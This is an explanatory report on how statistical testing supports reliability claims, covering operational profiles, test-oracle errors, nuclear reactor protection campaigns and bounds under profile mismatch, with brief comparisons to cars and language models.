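# Operational Profiles and Test-Oracle Error in Reliability Evidence for AI and Autonomous Systems

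## What does a run of passed tests show about reliability?

Reliability testing means running a system many times under realistic conditions, counting the failures, and using the count to estimate how often the system will fail in use. The result is usually stated with a confidence level, such as "fewer than one failure in a thousand uses, with 99% confidence". Nuclear engineers have needed such estimates for decades because British safety assessments include the probability that a reactor's emergency shutdown system will fail. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that answers requests and to an automated car, with miles in place of uses.

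Engineers want to test a program by running it because a good development process does not guarantee that a particular program will be reliable. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, points out that good practice yields reliable software at best "on average", so a careful team can still ship an unreliable program.

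### The basic terms, with one example

Suppose a pharmacy uses a program that reads each prescription and warns of dangerous drug combinations. Each prescription is a *demand*, an occasion when the system has to do its job. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the program makes a mistake on a prescription picked at random from those the pharmacy actually receives.

That business is mostly repeat prescriptions for common medicines, with a few unusual combinations for very sick patients. The *operational profile* gives this mix as a probability for each demand the program can meet in use. The *test profile* is the mix that testers feed in. The pfd depends on both the program and the profile, so a hospital that installs the same program may see a different failure rate from a high-street shop.

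The *test oracle* is the person or thing that determines whether each answer was right. Here it might be a senior pharmacist or a reference table of known interactions. It can err by accepting a wrong answer (a *missed failure*) or rejecting a right one (a *false alarm*). The *test harness* is the equipment that feeds in the prescriptions and records the results. The *configuration* is the exact version of the program under test, together with its drug database, settings and computer.

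The pfd measures uncertainty about which inputs will make a program fail and when they will arrive, which nobody knows beforehand. This uncertainty exists even though an ordinary program that fails on one input will fail on it every time. Some software experts once called probabilities of software failure meaningless because of this determinism, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recalled in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

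### From passed tests to a bound

If the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is q, a random demand passes with probability 1 − q. If the tests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the probability of passing the next, then N tests all pass with probability (1 − q)^N.

A program with a pfd of exactly 0.001 would pass 100 tests in a row about 90% of the time, 1,000 about 37% of the time, and 4,600 only about 1% of the time. So after 4,600 straight passes, either the pfd is below 0.001 or the testers have had luck that comes at most about once in a hundred tries.

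The general recipe fixes α, the chance of being fooled in this way that the testers will tolerate, and solves

(1 − q)^N = α

for q. The answer is the *confidence bound*, the highest pfd that the results do not rule out at confidence 1 − α. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − q) = ln α, and for small q the term ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so

q ≈ ln(1/α) / N.

The approximation is slightly conservative. At 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(100) is 4.605, so a bound of 0.001 takes about 4,600 passes. The exact count by this method is 4,603. At 95% confidence, ln(20) is 2.996, so 3,000 passes are enough for the same bound. A worked example in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) puts the bound for 3,000 passes at 0.0009986. A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many passes, so showing a pfd below 0.0001 at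 99% confidence takes about 46,000.

A bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) means little without its confidence level. The same 3,000 passes support a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence but only about 0.0015 at 99%. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a supplier could claim any pfd after a handful of tests by declaring a low enough confidence, and they advised customer and supplier to agree on the level before testing starts. Dividing failures by tests is even worse, because when there are no failures it gives a pfd of zero, however short the run.

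For systems that run continuously and have no separate demands to count, engineers assume that failures occur at a constant average rate λ, regardless of what went before (a Poisson process). The chance of no failure in time t is then e^(−λt). Setting this equal to α gives an upper bound of λ = ln(1/α)/t, which is about 3/t at 95% confidence and 4.6/t at 99%. If t is measured in miles, the bound is a rate per mile, which is why it takes so many test miles to show that events as rare as fatal crashes stay below a given rate.

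The testing time needed depends heavily on whether the claim is per demand or per hour. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives 4.61 million as the number of tests needed to show a probability of failure on demand below one in a million at 99% confidence. Ashmore's group at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had a test rig for a control algorithm that ran 320 cases per second on one processor core, so it could run that many tests in about four hours. Showing a failure rate below one in a million per hour, at the same confidence, takes 4.61 million hours of failure-free running, or about 526 years on one machine.

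In the classical treatment above, "99% confidence" means that if the pfd were 0.001 or worse, results this good would occur at most 1% of the time. It does not mean that the pfd has a 99% chance of being below 0.001. That claim requires a Bayesian treatment, which starts from a *prior* (a probability for each possible pfd before testing) and updates it on the results. Using a prior that treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Littlewood and Strigini found that 4,602 failure-free tests justify the claim. If one test fails, the total required rises to 6,635.

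A prior can also include existing knowledge about a program and its developers. Littlewood and Strigini compared a hypothetical small program from a competent team with a large one from a firm notorious for poor work. The classical formula requires the same number of passes for both, which seems wrong, while a Bayesian would require more for the second. The Bayesian method can also give the probability of failure in future use, which a user is likely to want to know. After those 4,602 passes, and from the same flat prior, there is still about an 18% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands.

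### Finding faults is a different job from measuring reliability

Most software testing aims instead to find faults so that programmers can remove them. Good testers therefore deliberately choose difficult inputs, such as the highest dose, a missing birth date, or two drugs with nearly the same name. Passing 3,000 of these tests is good news, but we can't use the formula to get a pfd from them because the testers didn't draw them from the operational profile.

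The number of faults found is also a poor guide to reliability. Littlewood and Strigini defined the *size* of a fault as the probability that it makes the program fail on a randomly chosen demand, and sizes vary enormously. They cited a 1984 analysis by Adams of faults in products in the field, which found that about 30% of the faults would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Suppose the pharmacy program contains fifty faults that each cause a failure once in ten million prescriptions, and one that causes a failure once in 500. Removing the fifty lowers the pfd by 0.000005, while removing only the one lowers it by 0.002, four hundred times as much.

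*Statistical testing*, in which test cases occur with the same probabilities as demands in real use, tends to find large faults first, because its chance of hitting a fault is proportional to the fault's size. Critics have long called it an inefficient way to find bugs. Littlewood and Strigini cited an AT&T programme based on it that reportedly cut customer-reported problems by a factor of ten, but they wanted more evidence and did not claim that it finds faults better than directed testing overall. Of the two methods, though, only statistical testing can measure reliability, however many faults directed tests find.

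### The conditions behind the formula

The failure-free calculation appears in IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable equipment. Bishop and Povyakalo report five conditions that the standard attaches to it for systems that respond to occasional demands:

1. The test data have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. The test runs are independent of one another as regards the cause of a failure.
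3. There is an adequate mechanism for detecting any failure.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. None of them fails.

The last two conditions are easy to check. The figure of 100 seems intended to keep the approximation accurate, since at that point it overstates the bound by about 2%. Bishop and Povyakalo also accepted the second condition for reactor protection systems, because operators normally reset such a system after each shutdown and the software always starts from the same state. That reasoning doesn't apply to software that carries memory from one run to the next, whose tests may be correlated. Correlated tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

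For the first condition to hold, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) insisted in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, the two distributions must be identical, and they gave a case where near-identity is not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A special combination of inputs switches this mode on, and records of past operation usually don't contain that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the old and new profiles agree on every other input.

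Bishop and Povyakalo read "adequate" in the third condition as requiring a perfect oracle, and Ladkin and Littlewood also asked for one that misses no failures and raises no false alarms. A reactor test comes close, since every simulated fault ought to shut the reactor down and anyone can see whether the system gave the signal. The pharmacist who checks 3,000 prescriptions by eye is a weaker oracle. Littlewood and Strigini remarked that real oracles usually make both kinds of error.

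A sixth condition is missing from the list: the item tested must be the item used. The omission is odd, because the same annex of the standard does require it elsewhere. The text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), the Indian adoption of the 2000 edition. There, anyone who pools operating experience from several sites must show that the software version is identical to the one that earned the record. (For the operational profile, the same passage asks only that it be "similar".)

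Testing the same software version is also not enough, because failures can depend on the hardware and the environment. One of Ashmore's listed assumptions is that the test hardware faithfully replicates the operational hardware. Littlewood and Strigini warned that testing on a faster or cheaper computer can hide failures that depend on timing or on the compiler. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Tests run only with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence.

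Ladkin and Littlewood called the information in the standard's annex "sparse and sometimes misleading". Assessors had told them about developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a safety rating. For the rating that covers pfds between 0.0001 and 0.001, the annex asks for 30,000 failure-free tests at 95% confidence. That is the number needed to support a pfd below 0.0001, the strict end of the band; Ladkin and Littlewood's table lists 3,000 for a pfd below 0.001. When a draft of the third edition came out in 2022, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* wrote that nearly everyone agreed the annex was not enough, but that they disagreed a lot about what to add.

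Daniels and Tudor rejected this approach in 2022, arguing that it is a mistake to model running software as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with a fixed chance of failure. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples break the constraints that any such model has to meet. This reply defends the mathematics, but it also means that the formula gives no valid bound for software that breaks those constraints, and the calculation doesn't show whether the software meets them.

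Doubt about a condition therefore reduces the confidence that the tests justify. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that, in the 4,602-test case, an assessor who is unsure that the oracle is perfect or the tests are representative should be less than 99% confident in the claim. How much less is generally hard to calculate and tends to be a matter of expert judgement. Four threats cause most of the problems, and each undermines a particular condition.

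| Threat | Condition it breaks | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Profile mismatch | Tests have the same distribution as real demands | The tests copy a high-street shop's business, but a hospital installs the program |
| Biased selection | Tests are random draws from real demands and independent of one another | Testers leave out illegible prescriptions, or run many near-copies of one case |
| Missed failures | A mechanism detects any failure | The pharmacist overlooks a wrong answer and records a pass |
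| Configuration change | The item tested is the item used (absent from the list of five) | The supplier updates the drug database after the tests |

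## How have reactor protection systems been tested for reliability?

A reactor protection system monitors temperatures, pressures and flows, and shuts the reactor down (a *trip*) when one of them passes a set limit. Few computer systems are better suited to statistical testing, because only certain plant faults create a demand, the right response is always to trip, and operators reset the system before the reactor starts again.

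*Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as NUREG/CR-7234, describes a full statistical testing campaign on a system from the Advanced Test Reactor, a 250-megawatt research reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. Separate loops of pressurised water carry experiments through the reactor's core. Each loop has a control system that runs its pumps, valves and heaters. It also trips the whole reactor if two out of three sensors show that the loop's flow or pressure is too low or its temperature too high. A loop that overheats or loses pressure can boil inside the core, which in this reactor raises the power. The team tested only the tripping function, on one loop.

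### From accident sequences to an operational profile

The reactor already had a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures combine into accidents and how often. The team took a list of *cutsets* from a revised version of this assessment. A cutset is a minimal set of failures sufficient to cause a given accident, here a power surge that starts in the loop. These events have a modeled frequency of 0.97 a year, so collecting 10,000 real demands would take about 10,000 years.

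The 200 most frequent cutsets account for 99% of that frequency. A script drew 10,000 tests from them, choosing each cutset with probability proportional to its frequency. The failure of one cooling-water pump makes up 54% of the total, so it should appear in about 5,400 tests. The rarest cutsets would each appear less than once on average.

A cutset identifies the part that fails but not how it fails, such as how quickly a valve closes or how large a pipe break is. The team therefore wrote 13 failure models, each with a quantity that the script picked at random. For one valve, the script picked a closing time uniformly between 15 and 45 seconds.

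Some of these choices were rough. Chu and colleagues gave a pump nearly equal chances of coasting to a halt and of seizing, although they expected coasting to be much more common. They also assumed the reactor was always at full power. They acknowledged that the effect of such simplifications on the final estimate is hard to quantify.

The profile is also narrower than 10,000 tests would suggest. The three most frequent cutsets, which make up 86% of the total, all cause the loop's heat exchanger to lose cooling. The team simulated all three in the same way, varying only the time heat transfer took to fall to zero, from 0 to 1,670 seconds. Roughly 8,600 of the tests therefore differed only in that time. They are a fair sample if real cooling failures vary in just this way, but they give little evidence about the rarer demands.

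### From the profile to electrical signals

RELAP5, a program that calculates the flow, pressure and temperature of water in reactor circuits, turned each sampled failure into a series of sensor readings a tenth of a second apart. Idaho's existing RELAP5 model of the loop lacked several parts that appear in the risk assessment, so the team substituted faults that the model could simulate. For example, they modelled a failed pressure heater as a small pipe break, and every fault in the secondary cooling circuit as a loss of heat transfer.

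A test computer converted the readings into the electrical currents that 14 real instruments would produce. It fed these currents to a development copy of the control system, which ran the same software version as the reactor's, and recorded when the trip outputs changed. The full system has 235 inputs, and the testers held the rest at dummy values because they assumed these do not affect tripping. The tests might therefore miss a fault in the control software that could disturb the protective software.

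### Deciding whether a trip was correct

A trip can come too late to help, so the test oracle also had to check timing. This was difficult because the test computer and the control system ran on separate clocks. The control system read its inputs every 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and could miss a reading that passed the limit for only a tenth of a second.

Chu and colleagues used a time window to judge when a trip should occur. The window opened at the first reading past a limit on two of the three sensors and closed half a second after the third such reading in a row. They counted trips before the window as early and trips after it as late.

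Idaho staff estimated the half second from their experience with the equipment, because the team had no engineering analysis of how fast the trip needed to be. That limit is stricter than the system's design requirements, which allow 0.78 seconds for low pressure and 1.13 seconds for low flow or high temperature. Idaho staff also told the team by telephone that their own criterion for success was five seconds.

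### The missing trip

The team reached this window only after a first run of the 10,000 tests, judged by an earlier version of the criterion, had produced 964 early trips, 27 late trips and one test with no trip. In that test, RF_316, a secondary cooling pump failed and the readings stayed past the limit for a long time.

Idaho staff repeated RF_316 a hundred times, and the system tripped every time. The test belonged to a batch in which the testers had recorded extra information, which added a one-millisecond delay to every record. The staff believed that the test set-up had caused the problem, although nobody identified the specific fault in it. Chu and colleagues did not count the problem as a failure.

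A hundred passes are fairly weak evidence here, because they show with 95% confidence only that the system fails this particular test less than 3% of the time. A fault with a 1% chance of appearing in each run would have about a 37% chance of never appearing in a hundred repeats. An intermittent fault is plausible because the alignment of the two clocks changed between repeats. Chu and colleagues mentioned transient hardware failures as a possible cause of the trouble in this batch, and wrote that the general difficulty of reproducing results might need more study.

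The team then ran all 10,000 scenarios again with better calibration and without the artificial noise it had added to the first set of signals. Each test now ended with a two-second signal that returned the system to its normal state. The first run did not include this step, so some of its tests may have started in a state left over from the previous test, which would weaken the assumption that the tests were independent.

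The system tripped in every test of the second run. This supports the staff's explanation only weakly, because a fault that appears on average once in 10,000 tests has about a 37% chance of not appearing in another 10,000.

### The late and early trips

In the second run, 9,939 trips fell inside the window, 45 were late and 16 were early. All the late trips came from the outlet temperature sensors, and all the early ones came from the inlet pressure sensors. This pattern suggested a systematic error in those channels. Idaho staff compared the currents the test computer was meant to send with the values the control system read, and fitted a straight line to the differences. When the team recalculated the expected trip times from the corrected values, no late trips remained and only four early ones did, none by more than 0.2 seconds.

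Chu and colleagues attributed the anomalies to small inaccuracies in the modules that convert signals between analogue and digital form. This explanation is much better supported than the one for RF_316, because they measured the error and showed that removing it eliminated nearly all the anomalies.

Some of the inaccurate modules, though, were part of the control system. An input module that reads slightly low on the test bench will presumably also read slightly low at the reactor and delay a real trip. The team therefore gave separate estimates for late and early trips and labelled them hardware failures. The number of late trips that count as failures depends heavily on the time allowed. Of the 45 late trips, 44 came within a second of the trip limit being passed and the other came after 1.2 seconds, so at most one broke the design requirement of 1.13 seconds.

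The rate of late trips also depended heavily on the profile. Outlet temperature set off the trip in only 77 of the 10,000 tests, and 45 of those 77 were late. If that kind of demand were common at the reactor, the overall rate of late trips would be many times higher.

### What the campaign can claim

The team had chosen 10,000 tests because the system's reliability goal was a pfd of 0.0001. With a flat prior, 10,000 tests without a failure give an average estimate of almost exactly 0.0001. This is a weaker claim than a confidence bound, since the same calculation leaves a 37% chance that the true pfd is above 0.0001.

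The table sets the published estimates beside the result of counting RF_316 as a failure, using the same prior.

| What counts as a failure | Failures in 10,000 tests | Average estimate of pfd | 95% upper bound | Chance that pfd is below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (published estimate for software) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 63% |
| The missing trip in the first run | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00047 | 26% |
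| The late trips in the second run (published estimate for hardware) | 45 | 0.0046 | 0.006 | Practically zero |

Counting the one missing trip doubles the average estimate, and the system then misses its goal. Bringing the average back to 0.0001 would take about 10,000 more tests without a failure. The second run can't simply count as those tests, because it reused the first run's scenarios instead of a new random sample.

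The difference between the two figures hardly matters for this reactor, because a separate plant protection system backs up the loop's trip function, and failures of that function contribute less than 2% of the estimated frequency of core damage. Where a system has no backup, the verdict on one unexplained test could decide whether it meets its target. An assessor of such a system should see both figures, and would have more reason to trust the lower one if the testers wrote down their rule for excluding results before testing.

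### British campaigns

Two earlier British test campaigns were smaller. Testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the protection system of Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, and 395 tests for Dungeness B, a gas-cooled station in Kent. If there were no failures, these tests would support upper bounds of about 0.0009 and 0.012 on the probability of failure per demand, at 99% confidence.

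EDF and AREVA later disagreed with Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation about how many tests to run for the UK EPR, a reactor design they had submitted for British approval. The regulator's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* sets out both positions. The companies proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and offered to look into another 50,000 on a simulator as research. The regulator still expected 50,000 tests on the final version of the software, and told the companies to work out how many were reasonably practicable.

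Fifty thousand passes would be enough to show a pfd below 0.0001 at 99% confidence. The main burden is time. If each test took ten minutes, 5,000 would need 35 days of continuous running and 50,000 would need 347. The regulator's document predates the construction of Hinkley Point C in Somerset, the first British station of this design, so it shows only what the regulator wanted, not how many tests the station's protection system eventually received.

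EDF Energy also uses statistical testing on smaller safety devices with lower reliability targets. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, reports tests of motor protection relays that showed a pfd below 0.01 with high confidence. The testing cost £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of the pandemic.

Engineers in another of these campaigns handled discrepancies more convincingly than the Idaho team handled RF_316. They ran more than 3,000 tests on a detector that should raise an alarm when strain changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds, and it missed some changes just past the limit. They found that it rounded its time setting down to the nearest five seconds, an undocumented feature. They changed the configuration and ran a fresh set of tests, with no failures. Because they knew the cause and restarted the count, they didn't have to argue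 for excluding the missed alarms.

The second device in the same alarm chain took longer than expected to restart after losing power. The engineers consulted the manufacturer, accepted the behaviour and added it to the operating instructions. In effect, they changed the test oracle after seeing the results, which is reasonable only if the slower restart does no harm at the plant.

### What cars and language models lack

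The Idaho team could draw its demands from a list of 200 cutsets because engineers had already worked out how the loop could fail. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a car may meet on the road or everything people may ask a language model. The correct response is also harder to define, because a car may need to brake, steer or carry on, and a question can have many acceptable answers.

The Idaho testers could also calculate every signal in advance, because a trip ends the event and the simulated readings don't need to respond to anything the system does before then. A self-driving car's actions change what it encounters next, so a simulator has to respond to each one. A language model usually starts fresh with each conversation, but within a conversation its earlier answers affect both the user's next question and the model's reply.

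## What happens to the claim when real use differs from the tests?

Even for a reactor, the operational profile is only an estimate, because the frequencies in a risk assessment can be wrong and can change as the plant ages. Bishop (2017), in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, says that engineers come close to knowing a program's input profile in nuclear protection. He adds that the test profile is still unlikely to match the operational one exactly, but engineers can rescale the confidence bound to allow for the difference.

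### A bound built from classes of demand

The method, which Bishop and Povyakalo worked out, starts by dividing demands into classes, such as the different kinds of plant fault. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of real use, and the system fails on a random demand from that class with probability qᵢ, its overall pfd is a weighted sum:

pfd = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

The weights given to different tasks can affect a reliability estimate as much as the system itself does. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives the example of an AI model that scores 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The model has no single reliability figure until someone specifies the mix of tasks.

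Suppose testers run nᵢ tests in each class and see no failures. The chance of this is (1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ and so on through the classes. The confidence bound is the highest pfd of any system for which that chance is at least α. Since 1 − q is never more than e^(−q), every such system satisfies

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ ln(1/α).

The left-hand side is the average number of failures to expect in the tests. At 95% confidence the limit is about 3, so the tests can't rule out a system that should have failed three times and was lucky. Each expected failure in class i corresponds to 1/nᵢ in that class's pfd, and so to pᵢ/nᵢ in the overall pfd. The worst case puts all three expected failures in the class where pᵢ/nᵢ is largest, which gives the bound

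pfd ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

One badly covered class therefore sets the bound, and thousands of extra passes in the other classes do nothing to lower it.

If the tests match real use, pᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/N in every class and the formula reduces to the familiar ln(1/α)/N. Otherwise the bound is multiplied by a *scale factor* S, the largest ratio of a class's share of real use to its share of the tests. S is the same at every confidence level. It is never less than 1, because both sets of shares add up to 100%, so if one class is rarer in use than in the tests, another must be more common. Making the tests harder than real use therefore can't lower the bound below ln(1/α)/N.

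If a class of demands has no tests, the system might fail on every demand in it. The Idaho tests left out the rarest 1% of modelled demands. If these form an untested class, no number of passed tests can bring the bound below 0.01, which is a hundred times the reliability goal of 0.0001. Any claim near that goal therefore needs an engineering argument that the omitted faults affect the loop in much the same way as the tested ones.

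### A worked example

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the bound with 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five classes. If the test profile matches real use, the 95% bound is about 0.001. They then suppose that class 3, which had only six tests, makes up 10.2% of real use instead of 0.2%, and that class 5 makes up 40% instead of 50%.

For each class, the table shows the highest pfd consistent with the test results at 95% confidence. The last column shows this pfd multiplied by the class's share of real use, assuming the system never fails in the other four classes.

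| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of real use | Highest pfd in the class | Resulting overall pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.013 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 0.0055 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.39 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 0.0042 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.0020 | 0.0008 |

Six passes can't rule out a system that fails on 39% of class 3. This has little effect on the overall bound while class 3 is 0.2% of use, but if its share rises to 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.040, forty times the original. The simple formula, with S equal to 51, gives 0.051 because its approximation is too pessimistic when the pfd within a class is large.

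Another way to reach 0.051 is to discard tests at random from the overrepresented classes until the rest match the new profile. All six tests in class 3 stay, but they must make up 10.2% of the total, so only 59 of the 3,000 tests remain. In 1992, Miller and colleagues suggested discarding tests, and Bishop and Povyakalo later supplied a formal justification.

### Extra tests as insurance

If the testers know which class's share of use is uncertain, they can allow for it with relatively few extra tests. To cover a possible rise of Δp in that share, they add N × Δp tests to the class. Here that means 300 more tests in class 3. With 306 passes, the class can grow to 10.2% of use without raising the original bound.

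But the uncertainty may extend beyond class 3. If any class's share of use might grow by ten percentage points, the worst case is now class 1, whose 234 tests would have to represent 17.8% of use. The bound is then about 0.0023. (Bishop and Povyakalo's table has 0.0022, apparently a misprint, since their formula gives 0.0023 and their text mentions a factor of 2.3.) Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes restores the original bound of 0.001 for any such change, but requires 50% more testing.

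How the tests are divided among the classes matters more than how many there are. If the team ran the same 1,500 extra tests in the old proportions, class 3 would get only three of them. The bound would fall to 0.0007 if the profile were right, but it would be 0.029 if class 3 were actually 10.2% of use.

Rare classes need the most attention, because a small absolute error can multiply their share many times. If engineers expect a demand once in a million but it could occur once in 10,000, S could be about 100. Bishop and Povyakalo propose a minimum number of tests for each class. With 50 rare classes and five tests each, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence. Those five tests cover a class that makes up as much as 0.1% of use.

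*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) turns the same idea into a regular process of finding the classes most sensitive to a change in use and then giving them the extra tests.

If nobody knows the profile at all, the number of tests needed rises steeply. Any class might make up nearly all of real use, so each one needs as many tests as a whole campaign would if the profile were known. A bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence then takes about 15,000 tests for five classes and 600,000 for 200.

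### Reweighting existing results

Testers who have already finished testing may prefer to keep all their results and reweight them. They multiply each result by its class's share of real use divided by that class's share of the tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this reweighting for AI systems whose existing test cases don't match the expected operating conditions.

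In the five-class example, each result in class 3 has a weight of 51, each result in class 5 has a weight of 0.8, and the rest have a weight of 1. If the testers had seen one failure in 3,000 tests, the unweighted estimate of the pfd would be 0.0003. Reweighting leaves the estimate near 0.0003 if the failure was in class 5 but raises it to 0.017 if the failure was in class 3.

An estimate that depends so much on six tests is not very precise. Statisticians often summarise the loss of precision with Kish's *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 3,000² / 18,060, or about 498, so the reweighted results are roughly as informative as 498 tests drawn from the new profile.

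Reweighting cannot bound the pfd when there are no failures, because every weight then multiplies zero. The estimated pfd and its estimated variance are both zero for any profile.

Putting the effective sample size into the usual formula can give bounds that are too low, as Bishop and Povyakalo showed for an equivalent formula that Ehrenberger proposed in 2013. In this example, an effective sample size of 498 tests would give a 95% bound of 0.006. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.0021, apparently leaving out the factor ln(1/α).) But a system that fails on 30% of class 3 and never elsewhere has a pfd of 0.031, five times the 0.006 bound, and still has a 12% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

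The effective sample size is misleading here because it ignores where the failures are. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) measured this problem in a related setting, the calibration of error ranges around predictions. It compared three changes of profile with the same effective sample size. The variance implied by that sample size was exact for one change, but the true variance was 12% higher than implied for another and 27% lower for the third. The error is much larger in the reliability example because a confidence bound must allow for the worst case, in which all the failures are in the class with the largest weight.

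Valid bounds for reweighted results therefore account for the largest weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that the standard binomial bounds don't apply, because reweighted outcomes are no longer simple passes and failures, and derives a bound that depends on the largest possible weight. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the allowance for sampling error grows in proportion to the largest weight. In the five-class example, the largest weight is 51, which equals S.

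These methods require the ratio between the two profiles. Experimenters can know it exactly when they create the mismatch themselves. For example, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) made the sampling of 4,961 coding sessions depend on their length. A supplier with a new customer usually has to estimate the ratio.

Reweighting also assumes that the system's chance of failure within each class stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which users will leave a service. A fault in joining two data tables records many active users as having no activity. Reweighting treats them like the truly inactive users in the old data, who were much more likely to leave, so it misjudges how well the model now performs.

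### How much do profile errors matter in practice?

Several older studies found that errors in the profile had surprisingly little effect on reliability estimates. Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, examined how errors in the assumed demand probabilities affect the estimated failure rate. According to Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, the error in the estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the probabilities in 99.4% of the configurations he studied.

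Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used a program with known faults to test reliability-growth models, which predict future failures from the pattern of failures seen while programmers fix faults. Errors in the operational profile did not greatly affect the predictions, although this result depended on how accurately the program had been tested.

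Chen, Mathur and Rego, however, simulated programs in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates* and found that the error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) also reports that a large industrial system performed differently in trials with early users than its developers had expected, and that they attributed the gap to differences in the profile.

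The weighted sum shows how both results can occur. Moving use from one class to another changes the pfd in proportion to the difference between their failure probabilities. Even a badly wrong profile makes no difference if all classes fail equally often, but if one class fails far more often than the rest, a small error in its share can change the pfd substantially.

Musa studied how much the failure rate changes for typical combinations of profile and failure probabilities, but the class-based bound covers every combination that the tests haven't ruled out. Six tests in class 3 are too few to show whether the system is typical, so Musa's finding doesn't mean the bound is too cautious.

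A mismatch can also make an estimate too pessimistic. *Adjusting Software Failure Rates that are Estimated from Test Data*, which includes two telecommunications case studies, reports that failure rates estimated from test data alone are usually higher than those in the field. It proposes calibrating the estimate with data from earlier releases. That makes sense for a supplier with many releases and plenty of recorded failures, but a new reactor protection system has neither.

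### Treating the profile as uncertain

Pietrantuono and colleagues object that worst-case bounds require more testing than accurate estimates do. They propose a two-stage Bayesian method instead. A Dirichlet distribution describes the assessor's beliefs about each class's share of use, and a separate Beta distribution for each class describes beliefs about its probability of failure on demand (pfd). In real use, each request adds to the count for its class, and each success or failure updates the estimate of that class's pfd.

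The first example is a software service that receives 4,000 requests in five classes and fails on five. Class 1 fails twice in 300 requests, and class 3 fails once in 1,500. With flat priors, the posterior mean probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.0099 for class 1 and 0.0013 for class 3. If class 1 makes up 10% of use and class 3 makes up 40%, the service's expected pfd is 0.0026. Swapping those two shares doubles the expected pfd to 0.0052, although the service hasn't changed.

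In the paper's next calculation, the 4,000 requests also determine the profile, which gives an expected pfd of 0.0025. Another 100 requests in a similar mix, all successful, lower it to 0.0024. If the next 100 instead arrive in a different mix and include four failures, it rises to 0.0034.

Uncertainty about the profile widens the range of plausible pfd values, which affects the chance that the true pfd exceeds a safety limit. By itself, it doesn't change the expected pfd, which depends on the profile only through the average share of demands in each class. An assessor who looks only at the expected pfd will therefore miss the change in risk.

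The Bayesian method can't make up for missing tests either. With flat priors, and class 3 at 10.2% of use, Bishop and Povyakalo's 3,000 passes give an expected pfd of 0.014 and a 95% chance that the pfd is below about 0.037, which is close to the classical bound of 0.040.

The flat priors also have a large effect. Even if the profile is exactly right, the same 3,000 passes give an expected pfd of 0.0003 when the assessor treats all demands as one class, but 0.0016 when the assessor divides them into five. The second estimate is higher because the assessor starts by assuming, separately for each class, that failure is as likely as success. Assessors therefore need to justify their priors as well as their classes.

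Pietrantuono and colleagues tried the method on five web services that process text. They ran 500 tests on each service with equal numbers expected in every class, then changed the shares at random by up to 30 percentage points to simulate real use. After 2,500 requests under the new profile, they compared their estimates with the failure rate in 10,000 more requests. The average error fell from 0.024 after testing to 0.005 after the 2,500 requests.

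Some of this improvement must come from having six times as much data. The services also failed on between 4% and 25% of requests, so there were plenty of failures to learn from. The comparison used a single run of each scenario. It shows that monitoring can correct a wrong profile for an ordinary web service, but it offers little help with a protection system that may go a year without a demand.

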